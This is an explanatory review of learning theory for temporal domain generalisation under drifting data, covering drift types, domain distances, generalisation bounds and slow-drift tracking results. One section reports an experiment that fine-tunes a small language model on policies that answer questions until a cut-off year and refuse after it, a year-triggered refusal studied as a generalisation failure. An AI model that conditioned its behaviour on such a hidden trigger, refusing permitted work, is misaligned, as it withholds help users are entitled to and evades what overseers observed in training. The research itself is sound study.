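# Generalising to future domains when the data distribution drifts: formal settings and guarantees

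## What does it mean to generalise to a future domain?

Temporal domain generalisation is the problem of learning from past data to predict well on later data when the data distribution keeps changing. The learner sees a time-ordered series of past datasets and no examples from future ones. Papers also call it evolving or non-stationary domain generalisation. It arises wherever people train a model once and keep using it. *Non-stationary Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) mentions satellite images of growing cities and clinical records in which disease prevalence shifts.

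Accuracy can drop substantially on data from after the training period. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image classifiers to tell male from female pupils in 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013. They trained each model on portraits up to a cut-off year, tested it on held-out portraits from that year and on portraits from later years, and averaged the results over many cut-off years. The best convolutional networks, which build their features from small local regions of an image, scored about 93% at the cut-off and about 79% afterwards. Across all the models, the drop ranged from about 7 to 14 percentage points, and when the test year was furthest from the cut-off, every model's accuracy was close to chance. They conclude that a model's accuracy within the training period does little to predict how well it will perform afterwards.

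### Learning from a single domain

A *domain* is a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. It determines how often each input occurs and which labels go with it. A predictor h maps inputs to labels, and a loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The *risk* R(h) is the expected loss of h on a domain, which under this 0–1 loss is the probability of an error. The learner can't compute the risk directly because the domain is unknown, but it can compute the *empirical risk* R̂(h), the average loss on n training examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from a fixed set, the *hypothesis class* H.

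This works only if a low empirical risk implies a low risk, and a rich class puts that in doubt: with enough predictors to choose from, some will fit the training labels by luck. Two measures of richness recur in the theory. The *VC dimension* of a class of yes/no classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class can fit noise. Attach to each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the predictor whose losses line up best with the signs:

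Rad(n) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ · (loss of h on example i) ]

The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) presents Rademacher complexity as the alternative that also depends on the data distribution. For a class with VC dimension d and a sample of n points, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times √(d/n), so halving this bound takes four times as much data.

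For n independent draws from one domain, and losses between 0 and M, the standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H at once:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(n) + M √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

"At once" matters because ERM picks its predictor after seeing the data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a bound of this kind by first showing that changing one example barely moves the worst gap between risk and empirical risk, so that gap stays close to its average. To bound the average, the proof introduces a hypothetical second sample and swaps examples between the two, which is where the random signs come from. The swap is valid only if both samples come from the same domain. If the second sample comes from a later domain, the argument fails at this step, and more examples from the past do not shrink the difference between past and future.

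### A line that turns

These quantities are easy to compute by hand in a small example. Points are distributed uniformly on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. The line turns by a fixed angle at every time step.

Suppose the learner finds the line exactly at time T and then freezes its classifier. Once the true line has turned by a total of *a* degrees, the old and new lines form two opposite wedges, each *a* degrees wide, and the classifier is wrong on every point in them. The wedges cover 2*a* of the 360 degrees, so the error is *a*/180, for *a* up to 180. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) uses the same identity for points uniform on a sphere, where the error of a linear separator is its angle to the true one, in radians, divided by π.

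The class of lines through the centre has VC dimension 2. As the line rotates through a full turn, it passes over each point twice, so it can produce at most 2n different labellings of n points. It can therefore produce all four possible labellings of two points, but at most six of the eight possible labellings of three points.

*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) defines the *drift rate* Δ as an upper bound on the probability that two consecutive target functions disagree on a random input. If the line turns 1 degree per step, Δ = 1/180, or about 0.006. The frozen classifier then reaches an error of 0.1 after 18 steps and is no better than chance after 90. If the line turns 18 degrees per step, Δ = 0.1. The frozen classifier is then at chance after five steps and wrong on every input after ten. After twenty steps, the line has returned to its starting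 position and the classifier is perfect again.

Experimenters use the faster speed. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which two interlocking crescents of points rotate 18 degrees per step, with 15 source domains and five unseen ones. In this test the points move along with the boundary between the classes, whereas on the circle only the labels change.

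### The formal problem

Pham and colleagues state the general problem as follows. There are T *source domains* D₁, …, D_T, in order, and the learner holds a dataset of n independent draws from each. After them come K *target domains* D_{T+1}, …, D_{T+K}; K is the *horizon*. The learner has no data from the targets, not even unlabelled inputs. It must output predictors h_{T+1}, …, h_{T+K} from H, one for each target, and the measure of success is the average target risk:

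(1/K) Σ R_t(h_t), summed over t = T+1, …, T+K

No learner can guarantee an error below one half on a future domain without an assumption that links the future to the past. For any binary task, two futures can share the same past but have opposite labels, so a predictor with error e in one has error 1 − e in the other. One possible assumption is that the drift is slow, so the next domain lies close to the last one. Another is that the domains follow a mechanism, a rule that maps each domain to the next and that the learner can learn from the sources. In the circle example, given the angle per step, a learner can place every future line exactly, however large the angle.

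This also separates the problem from older work on data streams. According to *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), that work treats drift as unpredictable and often adapts only after detecting a change, while temporal domain generalisation tries to use whatever is predictable about the change in advance.

Several related problems differ in the data available to the learner or in the goal. In ordinary domain generalisation, the learner also has no target data, but it treats the source domains as an unordered collection, usually as independent draws from a meta-distribution over domains. In domain adaptation, the learner has target data during training, typically with few labels or none. In gradual domain adaptation, it has samples from both the target and a series of domains that change slowly towards it. Continual learning also involves training on a sequence of tasks, but its main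 goal is to preserve performance on the earlier ones.

### Where the settings differ

Papers that share the general problem make different choices within it, and the choices affect what a result means.

The oldest is how much data each time step brings. Hanneke and colleagues give the learner one labelled point per step, as do Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*. The learner then never sees enough of any domain to learn it alone, so it has to pool points from different times. With a thousand points per step on the circle, it can estimate each line to within a fraction of a degree and track how it turns. The same Δ makes learning much harder with one point per step, because the distribution drifts far more for each example collected.

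Papers also use different horizons. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, test their model only on domain T+1, while Pham and colleagues allow any K. The frozen classifier on the circle has a higher error over a longer horizon. At 1 degree per step, its error is 0.006 on the next domain and averages about ten times that over the next twenty.

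Another choice is whether to use one predictor for all target domains or a separate one for each. Suppose there are five target domains and the true line rotates by 18 degrees from each to the next. The best single line is the middle one of the five true lines, which is off by 36, 18, 0, 18 and 36 degrees across the domains, for an average error of 0.12. Even with perfect knowledge of the future, a learner could not do better with one fixed line, but it would make no errors with five.

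Most formulations assume that domains are evenly spaced in time. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lets the source domains fall at arbitrary moments and asks for a predictor at any moment. Its example is a public opinion classifier trained on tweets posted only around political events. The method has to assume that the relation between inputs and labels changes smoothly. Yu and colleagues formalise this distinction. In the discrete setting, the time stamps are evenly spaced and the target is the next domain, while in the continuous setting the gaps vary and the target can lie at any future time.

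Finally, the learner may have all the source domains at once or receive them one at a time. *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies the second case, because retraining on an ever-growing archive takes a lot of computation. The learner can use only the current domain's examples, though it may keep summaries of earlier domains (the mean and spread of each feature), and it only has to generalise to domains that are not too far ahead.

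| Work | Data per time step | Targets | Timing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Muñoz Medina | one labelled example | the next domain | equal steps | one predictor |
| Hanneke and colleagues | one labelled example | the next example, at every step | equal steps | a new classifier at each step |
| Bai and colleagues | a dataset | the next domain | ordered steps | network parameters for each step |
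| Xie and colleagues | a dataset, with no access to earlier ones | K domains in the near future | ordered steps | one network, with forecast feature statistics |
| Pham and colleagues | n examples | K domains | ordered steps | a sequence of predictors |
| Cai, Bai and colleagues | a dataset of any size | any moment | arbitrary times | network parameters as a function of time |

The works also measure success differently. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the true labelling function belongs to the hypothesis class at every step, so zero error is always possible in principle, and they bound the error itself. Mohri and Muñoz Medina drop that assumption. For ERM, they bound how much worse the learner does on the next domain than the best predictor in H, which may itself do poorly.

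### What can drift

*Drift* is any change in the domain over time. The domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y), which can be factored as either P(Y|X)·P(X) or P(X|Y)·P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies drift by which of these factors changes.

- In *covariate shift* the inputs change, and P(Y|X), the relation of labels to inputs, stays fixed. Cameras improve, say, but the same face still gets the same label.
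- In *label shift* the frequencies of the labels change, and P(X|Y) stays fixed: a disease becomes more common while its symptoms remain what they were.
- In *concept drift* P(Y|X) itself changes, so that the same input now calls for a different label. The turning line is a pure case, since its inputs never change.

Terminology varies. Many authors, including Yu and colleagues, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. A change in P(Y|X) is also called *real drift*, and a change in the inputs alone is also called *virtual drift*, as in *CaDrift* (2026).

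The categories also overlap, because label shift generally changes P(Y|X) too. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have some symptom, however common the disease is. If one person in ten is sick, half of those with the symptom have the disease. If one in two is sick, 90% of those with the symptom have it. Covariate shift can also hurt prediction, even though the ideal prediction for each input stays the same. A limited hypothesis class may not contain the ideal predictor, and which of its members comes closest depends on the distribution of the inputs.

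Real data tend to mix these kinds of drift. In the yearbook portraits, the two labels stay roughly balanced over the century, and Holzinger and Colletti attribute the loss of accuracy to covariate and concept drift together, as hairstyles and clothing changed. In their collection of scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, both the mix of subjects and the terminology changed, but most model families lost only about 3 points of AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks right answers above wrong ones. Their explanation is that the pretrained language model under all these classifiers had already learned the later vocabulary.

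Drift can be abrupt, with all the change in one step, or incremental, with a slight change at every step. It can also be recurrent, returning to an earlier state as the seasons do. The line on the circle drifts incrementally from one step to the next and returns to its starting position after a full turn.

### How far apart are two domains?

To say that drift is slow, one needs a distance between domains, and the literature uses several.

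The *total variation distance* between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. The L₁ distance, common in older papers on drift, is twice as large. Total variation ignores the loss function and the hypothesis class, so it can be large even when every predictor in the class has nearly the same error on both distributions. For example, if the line on the circle stays still but the inputs fall on 3,600 evenly spaced points instead of anywhere on the circle, the total variation distance between the two domains is 1, because the grid has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. Yet the error of any classifier that splits the circle with a line through the centre changes by less than 0.001.

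The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their even mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under P of log(P/M). With base-2 logarithms, JS lies between 0 and 1. If a fair coin flip decides whether one example is drawn from P or Q, JS is the average number of bits of information the example gives about the result of the flip. JS has the same limitations as total variation, and on the grid it is also at its maximum. Neither measure accounts for how far the inputs have moved, so both equal 1 whenever two distributions have no overlap, however far apart they are.

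Mohri and Muñoz Medina work instead with the *discrepancy*, which builds the learning problem into the distance:

disc(D, D′) = max over h in H of | R_{D′}(h) − R_D(h) |

The discrepancy is the most that moving from D to D′ can change the risk of any predictor in the class H. It can be zero for two different domains, because it doesn't measure differences that leave those risks unchanged. Which differences it measures therefore depends on H. For example, if H contained only the two constant predictors, "always positive" and "always negative", the discrepancy between any two positions of the turning line would be zero, since both predictors are wrong half the time wherever the line is.

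A second version of the discrepancy can be estimated from unlabelled examples alone. It measures how much the expected disagreement between pairs of predictors h and h′ from the class changes between the two input distributions. It can replace the labelled version only while one fixed function from the class labels both domains, which is not the case under concept drift. In the circle example, the input distribution never changes, so the label-free discrepancy stays at zero while the frozen classifier goes from perfect to entirely wrong.

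For the turning line, with H the class of lines through the centre, all of these can be worked out exactly.

| Distance between consecutive domains | 1 degree per step | 18 degrees per step |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| L₁ distance | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| Square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.075 | 0.32 |
| Discrepancy, with labels | 0.006 | 0.1 |
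| Discrepancy, without labels | 0 | 0 |

The same Δ can therefore stand for different amounts of drift in different papers. The square root matters most when the drift is slow. The bounds of Pham and colleagues use the square root of the divergence, which at 1 degree per step is more than thirteen times the error that the drift causes in one step.

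## Why do guarantees for unordered domains fail over time?

Most theory of domain generalisation ignores time and treats the target as one more domain of the same kind as the sources. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from blood testing. A laboratory measures properties of individual cells in a patient's sample, and an expert marks the cells that matter for the diagnosis. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain. A program should mark a new patient's cells using the marked samples of many past patients, and the order in which those patients arrived makes no difference.

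### A pool of domains

The formal version has a probability distribution μ over domains, the *meta-distribution*, which works like a pool from which domains come at random. T source domains come independently from μ, and n examples come independently from each of them. The target is another independent draw from μ, and the learner wants a low expected risk on it:

R_μ(h) = E [ R_D(h) ], for a random domain D from μ

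The domains in the pool may differ in their inputs, in the relation of labels to inputs, or in both.

Blanchard and colleagues study predictors that use unlabelled inputs from the target domain as well as the input to classify, which isn't possible when the target lies in the future. Their predictors come from a kernel method, which compares both inputs and whole input distributions by similarity. They bound the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on a new domain, assuming that the predictor knows the new domain's input distribution exactly. For common choices of kernel, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times

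√( (ln T + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + √( 1/T ) + √( ln(1/δ) / T )

for all predictors up to a fixed size at once. The term with n in the denominator covers the error in estimating each source domain's input distribution from n examples. The other terms reflect how well T domains represent the pool, and more data per domain doesn't reduce them.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a similar bound for predictors that use no target data at all. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every h in H satisfies

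R_μ(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(Tn) + 2 Rad(T) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2Tn ) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2T )

Here R̂(h) is the average loss on all Tn training examples. Rad(Tn) measures how well the class can fit noise on all of those examples, and Rad(T) measures the same for T examples, one from each domain.

The number of domains affects the bound far more than the number of examples. With 15 source domains, 1,000 examples in each and δ = 0.05, the last term that involves n is about 0.03, but the last term overall is 1.05. Risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that last term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains, however much data each one held. At one domain per year, collecting them would take about 1,660 years.

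### How many domains are enough?

A predictor with low average risk can still fail badly on some domains. An average error of 0.25 might mean that it is perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong on every input in the rest. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set a stricter goal, which is an error of at most some threshold τ on nearly every domain in the pool. Besides independent draws, they assume only that some single predictor in H has an error below τ, by some margin, on every domain.

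The answer depends on a new measure of complexity, the *domain shattering dimension*. Given the threshold τ and a margin α, the class H *shatters* a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some predictor in H has error below τ − α on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that H can shatter. It is analogous to the VC dimension for a single domain, with domains in place of inputs and low or high error in place of the two labels.

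The turning line gives a small example. Let each domain be a position of the true line, let H contain all lines through the centre, and set τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1. A line then has low error if it is less than 36 degrees from the true one, and high error if it is more than 54 degrees away. Domains at 0 and 45 degrees form a shattered set: the line at 22 degrees has low error on both, those at −20 and 65 degrees each have low error on only one, and the line at 180 degrees has high error on both. No set of three domains can be shattered, because one line can have low error on all three only if they lie within a 72-degree arc, and then any line with low error on the outer two also has low error on the middle one. The dimension is therefore 2.

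Dwork and colleagues show that a variant of ERM succeeds. It picks the predictor whose highest error on any source domain is lowest. If the dimension is d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of the pool on which this predictor's error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

(d log² T + log(1/δ)) / T

so the number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to d. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter threshold. The dimension is never more than a constant times the VC dimension times log(1/α), so any class that is learnable on one domain is also learnable in this sense.

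Ordinary ERM can fail at this task. Suppose one predictor has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has an error of 0 on half of the domains and 0.5, no better than chance, on the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error on the pooled data is lower, 0.25 against 0.3.

The assumption that one predictor works in every domain is mild for patients in a hospital, but drift can violate it. On the circle, a fixed line can keep its error below 0.3 only while the true line stays within an arc of less than 108 degrees. If the true line makes a full turn, every fixed line will at some moment misclassify all inputs at once.

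### Beating empirical risk minimisation

When domains are drawn independently, plain ERM is hard to improve on. Li and colleagues show that, for typical hypothesis classes, its expected risk approaches that of the best predictor in H at a rate of 1/√(Tn) + 1/√T. They argue that anyone who claims a better method should prove a faster rate, or at least a smaller constant. The alternative is to prove that the chosen class extrapolates to new domains without further data. They expect such a proof to require specific assumptions about how the data arise. Methods that use the order of the domains take this second approach.

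Experiments published in 2020 supported the same conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods previously evaluated with different datasets, networks and tuning. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. When they tuned each method on held-out data from the source domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains. The best rival, CORAL, which aligns the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averaged 67.2%. Under this and two other ways of tuning, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. They left open the possibility of improvement. Their ERM was stronger than earlier versions, probably because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned more carefully, and rival methods might gain from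 the same changes.

Li and colleagues later attributed these results to model complexity. They argued that the specialised methods differ mainly in how tightly they restrict the predictor, and that new domains need a tighter restriction than familiar ones. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on fixed image features, with one setting controlling complexity. Accuracy on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, was 45.4% when they chose that setting by leaving out a whole source domain at a time, and 38.8% when they chose it on held-out images from the same source domains. On some other datasets, the validation method made almost no difference. DomainBed's results had favoured validation on familiar domains, and Li and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to noisy tuning of deep networks.

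Leaving out one domain at a time gives a sound estimate of performance on a new domain drawn at random from the same pool, but it is a poor test of forecasting. If the domains are the years 2010 to 2020, a model tested on 2015 has already trained on data from 2014 and 2016.

### Where the argument breaks

The proof by Li and colleagues shows where the order of the domains starts to matter. Its first step compares the average training loss with the average risk over the T source domains. This step requires independent examples, but they may come from different distributions, so it still holds when the distribution drifts across the source domains. With enough data, the learner can accurately estimate any predictor's average risk over those past domains.

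Next, the proof compares the source domains with the pool. It reuses the swapping argument from the single-domain bound, with whole domains in place of examples. It draws T imaginary fresh domains from μ and swaps source domains with them at random. The swaps are valid because both sets of domains come from the same pool, and they lead to the term Rad(T).

When the domains are ordered, the swap is no longer valid. Swapping the domain of interest, D_{T+1}, with D₃, for example, produces a history in which the line jumps ahead and then back. That history need not be as likely as the real one. Independence also fails, since each domain resembles the one before it, but this alone is a smaller problem. If the domains come from a stable process whose dependence on the past gradually fades, similar bounds hold with a smaller effective number of domains. A pool that changes over time is harder to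 deal with, because even many past domains don't show how it will change next unless something is known about the pattern of change.

The turning line shows the size of the mistake. Suppose the line turns 1 degree per step and the fifteen source domains lie at 0, 1, …, 14 degrees. The best single line for all of them is at 7 degrees, with an average error of 0.02. This would also be the expected error on the next domain if its position were drawn at random from these fifteen. But the next domain is at 15 degrees, where the error is 0.04, and by the twentieth future domain the error is 0.15. More examples from the source domains would only make the estimate of 0.02 more precise.

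Shuffling the datasets also discards their order, the one piece of information that could help predict the next dataset. If the line had turned from 14 degrees down to 0, it would have produced the same fifteen datasets, but its next position would be −1 degree instead of 15.

Some theories replace the random pool with the assumption that the target is a *mixture* of the source domains: each target example comes from source domain t with some probability w_t. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average,

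R(h) = Σ w_t R_t(h) ≤ max over t of R_t(h)

so a predictor that does well on every source domain does well on every mixture of them, whatever the weights. This covers a future in which familiar conditions return in new proportions. It doesn't cover the turning line. Between 14 and 15 degrees lies a thin wedge of points, with another opposite it, whose labels were the same in all fifteen source domains and flip in the next one. Every mixture of the past gives those points their old labels.

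This problem appears slightly in DomainBed's results on Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with each angle treated as a domain. ERM reached about 99% accuracy when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one of the four middle angles, but 95.6% when they held out 0 degrees and 96.7% when they held out 75. Li and colleagues found a much larger difference with linear classifiers on raw pixels, which reached 77% to 80% at the middle angles and below 60% at both ends. Averaging over the held-out angles combines middle and end cases, but a future domain is always at the end of the range.

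### Two worlds with the same past

Without an assumption that links the future to the past, no learner can guarantee an error below one half, because two futures with opposite labels can follow the same past. Call these two worlds A and B, and let them have the same distribution of inputs at time T+1. Any predictor h is wrong about each example in exactly one of them, so its errors on that domain satisfy

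R_A(h) + R_B(h) = 1

and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The learner can't avoid this through its choice of h. Its training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so it is as likely to choose any given predictor in one as in the other. The two expected errors, averaged over the data and any random choices the learner makes, therefore still sum to 1. This holds for every hypothesis class, every algorithm and every amount of past data. Unlabelled inputs from the future domain wouldn't help either, because their distribution is also the same in both worlds. With k possible labels instead of two, shifting the labels in a cycle gives k worlds, and the expected error in one or more of them is at least 1 − 1/k (0.9 for ten labels).

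This result does not apply when domains are drawn independently from a pool, because such surprises are then unlikely. If a tenth of the domains in the pool had flipped labels, the chance of seeing none of them would be about 21% with 15 source domains and about 0.5% with 50. Unlike in worlds A and B, past domains therefore provide information about how often the labels flip.

Even though real labels rarely all flip overnight, the proof shows that any useful guarantee has to rule out one of the two worlds. That requires an assumption that past data alone can't confirm. The simplest such assumption is slow drift, under which the two futures can differ on only a small share of inputs.

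### When a new regime arrives

A less extreme version of the argument applies when conditions are usually stable but sometimes change abruptly. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a world that switches at random between a calm regime and a crisis regime, each with its own domain. The probabilities for the next regime depend only on the present one. The present regime is calm, and the next step brings a crisis with probability p.

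Suppose that the training data contain only calm periods. A crisis brings a kind of input that never occurs in calm times, and this input makes up a share m of the crisis domain. In one possible world its correct label is 1, in the other it is 0, and everything else is the same. The learner has no evidence about the label. The new input makes up a share p·m of the next step's distribution, so in at least one of the worlds the learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least

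p · m / 2

regardless of how much calm data it has. Poudel states the bound without the factor of one half, once one applies the paper's own definition of the distance between regimes. The proof supports only the smaller figure, and a learner that tosses a fair coin on the new input attains it in both worlds.

For example, if p is 0.02 and m is 0.5, the bound is only 0.005 because it averages over the chance of a crisis, but once the crisis comes, the excess error is 0.25.

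The bound relies on strong assumptions: there are exactly two regimes, the crisis contains inputs that never occur in calm periods, and the training data include no crises. If the training data do include some crises, the unavoidable excess error shrinks towards zero at a rate of one over the square root of the effective sample size. When regimes last a long time, the effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of observations. Suppose a crisis begins with probability 0.01 on each calm day and ends with probability 0.04 on each crisis day. Poudel's method of dividing the data into nearly independent blocks then counts 2,000 days as only ten observations.

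Poudel also derives an exact formula for the change in risk between training and the next step. If crises make up a share π of the training distribution, and R₀ and R₁ are a predictor's risks in calm and crisis, then

future risk − training risk = (p − π) · (R₁ − R₀)

A predictor's performance therefore does not drop on future data if the training data contain crises in the same proportion, or if the predictor does equally well in crises and outside them.

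To test how useful this is, Poudel took daily prices from 2000 to 2025 for ten stock indices and used a statistical model to label each day as calm or crisis. Poudel then trained five types of classifier on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day, and tested them on the following two years. Across 84 such windows, a penalty based on the formula had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual gap in risk when Poudel computed it with the share of crisis days that really occurred. That share also enters the calculation of the gap, which weakens this evidence. When Poudel estimated the penalty from the training period alone, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell the two regimes apart almost perfectly after the fact, but the timing of crises was hard to predict. The estimate used the chance of a crisis on the next day to stand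 in for the share of crisis days over two years, so a better forecast may well be possible.

### Policies that agree up to a given year

The same ambiguity can exist inside a model. If two predictors behave identically on all past data but differently afterwards, past performance can't show which one training produced. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to demonstrate this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They took multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and put a year from 2024 to 2027 in front of each. The questions didn't depend on the year.

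They then defined three policies, or rules for responding. Under each policy, a model answers correctly up to that policy's cut-off year and refuses to answer from then on. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model, on 6,753 sample responses drawn from the three policies in unequal shares.

| Policy | Share of sample responses | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
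| Cutoff-2024 | 80% | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Cutoff-2025 | 15% | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Cutoff-2026 | 5% | answers | answers | answers | refuses |

Every sample response began with the name of its policy, so the experimenters could see which policy the model was following. After fine-tuning, the model followed Cutoff-2024 in 78% of its responses. The experimenters then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, first on 500 questions labelled 2025 and then on 500 labelled 2026. This imitates a developer who keeps a model up to date by retraining it on recent tasks. The model followed Cutoff-2025 in 81% of its responses after the first round and Cutoff-2026 in 96% after the second. Each round raised accuracy on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

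That zero follows from the setup, since all three policies refuse questions from 2027. The first round is more informative because the reward gave no reason to prefer Cutoff-2025 or Cutoff-2026, which both answer every question from 2025. The model settled mostly on Cutoff-2025, which had started with three times as many sample responses as Cutoff-2026. This is consistent with Barzdukas and colleagues' proof that, in an idealised mixture of fixed policies, training widens the lead of whichever highest-reward policy began ahead.

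They describe the construction as deliberately artificial, and it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such policies. However, the ambiguity would remain even if the mixture had included the missing fourth policy, one that answers in every year. That policy would have earned exactly the same reward as Cutoff-2026 in both rounds, so only its starting share could have determined whether the model answered questions from 2027.

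## What can be guaranteed when drift is slow?

If consecutive domains are never more than Δ apart, the best predictor for the latest domain is at most 2Δ worse on the next domain than the best predictor there. But the learner has to find that predictor from examples, nearly all of which come from earlier domains. Guarantees for slow drift therefore depend on a compromise between using only recent examples, which are few, and including older ones, which are out of date.

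### A target that moves within the class

Helmbold and Long introduced the standard model of slow drift in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991) and gave a fuller account in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994). They compare the learner to Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, and ask how long one can nap before losing touch with the world.

In the model, an adversary chooses a fixed distribution of inputs and a sequence of target functions from the hypothesis class H. At each step, some predictor in H is therefore perfect, but which one can change from step to step. Consecutive targets disagree on a random input with probability at most Δ. The learner sees one input per step, predicts its label and then learns the correct label.

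Helmbold and Long's algorithm uses only the last m examples and picks the predictor that disagrees with the fewest of their labels. The proof that this works has three steps.

1. The current target f disagrees with a label from j steps ago with probability at most jΔ. Over the last m labels, it therefore disagrees with a share of about mΔ/2 on average.
2. The chosen predictor h disagrees with no more of these labels than f does. Wherever h and f differ on a past input, one of them disagrees with its label, so h and f differ on a share of at most about mΔ of the past inputs.
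3. If m is at least a constant times (d/ε) log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension of H, then with high probability every predictor with error above ε differs from f on more than ε/2 of the past inputs. So if mΔ is well below ε, the error of h is at most ε.

The window must be long enough for step 3 and short enough to keep mΔ below ε. Both are possible if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d log(1/ε)), which means that the learner can reach an error of order

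√( dΔ log(1/Δ) )

In *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, Long (1999) later used a different algorithm to remove the logarithm, so the error is of order √(dΔ).

An engineer can use the same result to decide how often to collect data. Helmbold and Long give the example of an assembly line whose machines slowly drift out of alignment. If the drift per hour is constant, inspecting items four times as often divides Δ by four and halves the error bound.

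### Why no algorithm can do better

To show that √(dΔ) is the right order, Helmbold and Long imagine a water truck driving down a dusty road. The truck is either spraying water or empty, with equal probability. Each minute, the learner predicts whether a random point on the road is wet, and is then given the answer. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first answer for a point behind the truck reveals whether the truck is spraying. The learner has to predict that answer without this information, so its prediction is wrong half the time.

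Suppose there are n roads, each with its own truck and an equal share of the inputs. The trucks start at the same time and together pass a share Δ of all inputs per step, so the target drifts at a rate of at most Δ. After t steps, a random point lies behind a truck with probability tΔ. The probability that no earlier point fell behind that particular truck is about exp(−t²Δ/2n). At t = √(n/Δ), these two probabilities are √(nΔ) and about 0.61. Their product, halved because a guess is wrong half the time, gives an error of about 0.3√(nΔ). Helmbold and Long's full proof gives a slightly weaker bound. When nΔ is below 1, no algorithm can guarantee an error below √(nΔ)/e², or about 0.14√(nΔ).

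They then show that this problem is a special case of learning each of two classes: halfspaces, which separate positive from negative points with a flat boundary, and boxes with sides parallel to the axes. For both classes, √(dΔ) is therefore the best possible rate up to a constant, even with unlimited computing power.

These lower bounds are for the worst case. Some input distribution and sequence of targets are this hard, but other sequences with the same Δ can be much easier. The example is difficult because the learner can't predict the random choice of whether each truck sprays. In *Learning under persistent drift*, Freund and Mansour (1997) instead studied steady drift in one direction, where the distribution moves at a constant rate, possibly fast, from one extreme to another. They showed how to estimate a predictor's current error by weighting past examples.

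### When no predictor is perfect

Real labels are often noisy, and the class H may not contain a good predictor. The learner can then be expected only to come close to the best predictor in H, so the relevant measure is its *excess error*, the amount by which its error exceeds that predictor's.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, allowed the distribution itself to drift, with Δ as a bound on the total variation distance per step. For a fixed target with drifting inputs, his upper bound on the error first falls as d/t after t examples and then levels off at the order of d^(2/3) √Δ. He also gave a first condition under which learning is possible when the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, came close to settling that case. An excess error of ε is achievable if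 Δ is at most a constant times ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and it is not achievable in general if Δ is more than a constant times ε³/d. Long again removed the logarithm, which leaves an excess error of order

(dΔ)^(1/3)

When drift is slow, ∛(dΔ) is much larger than √(dΔ). With d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the cube root is 0.022 and the square root is 0.003.

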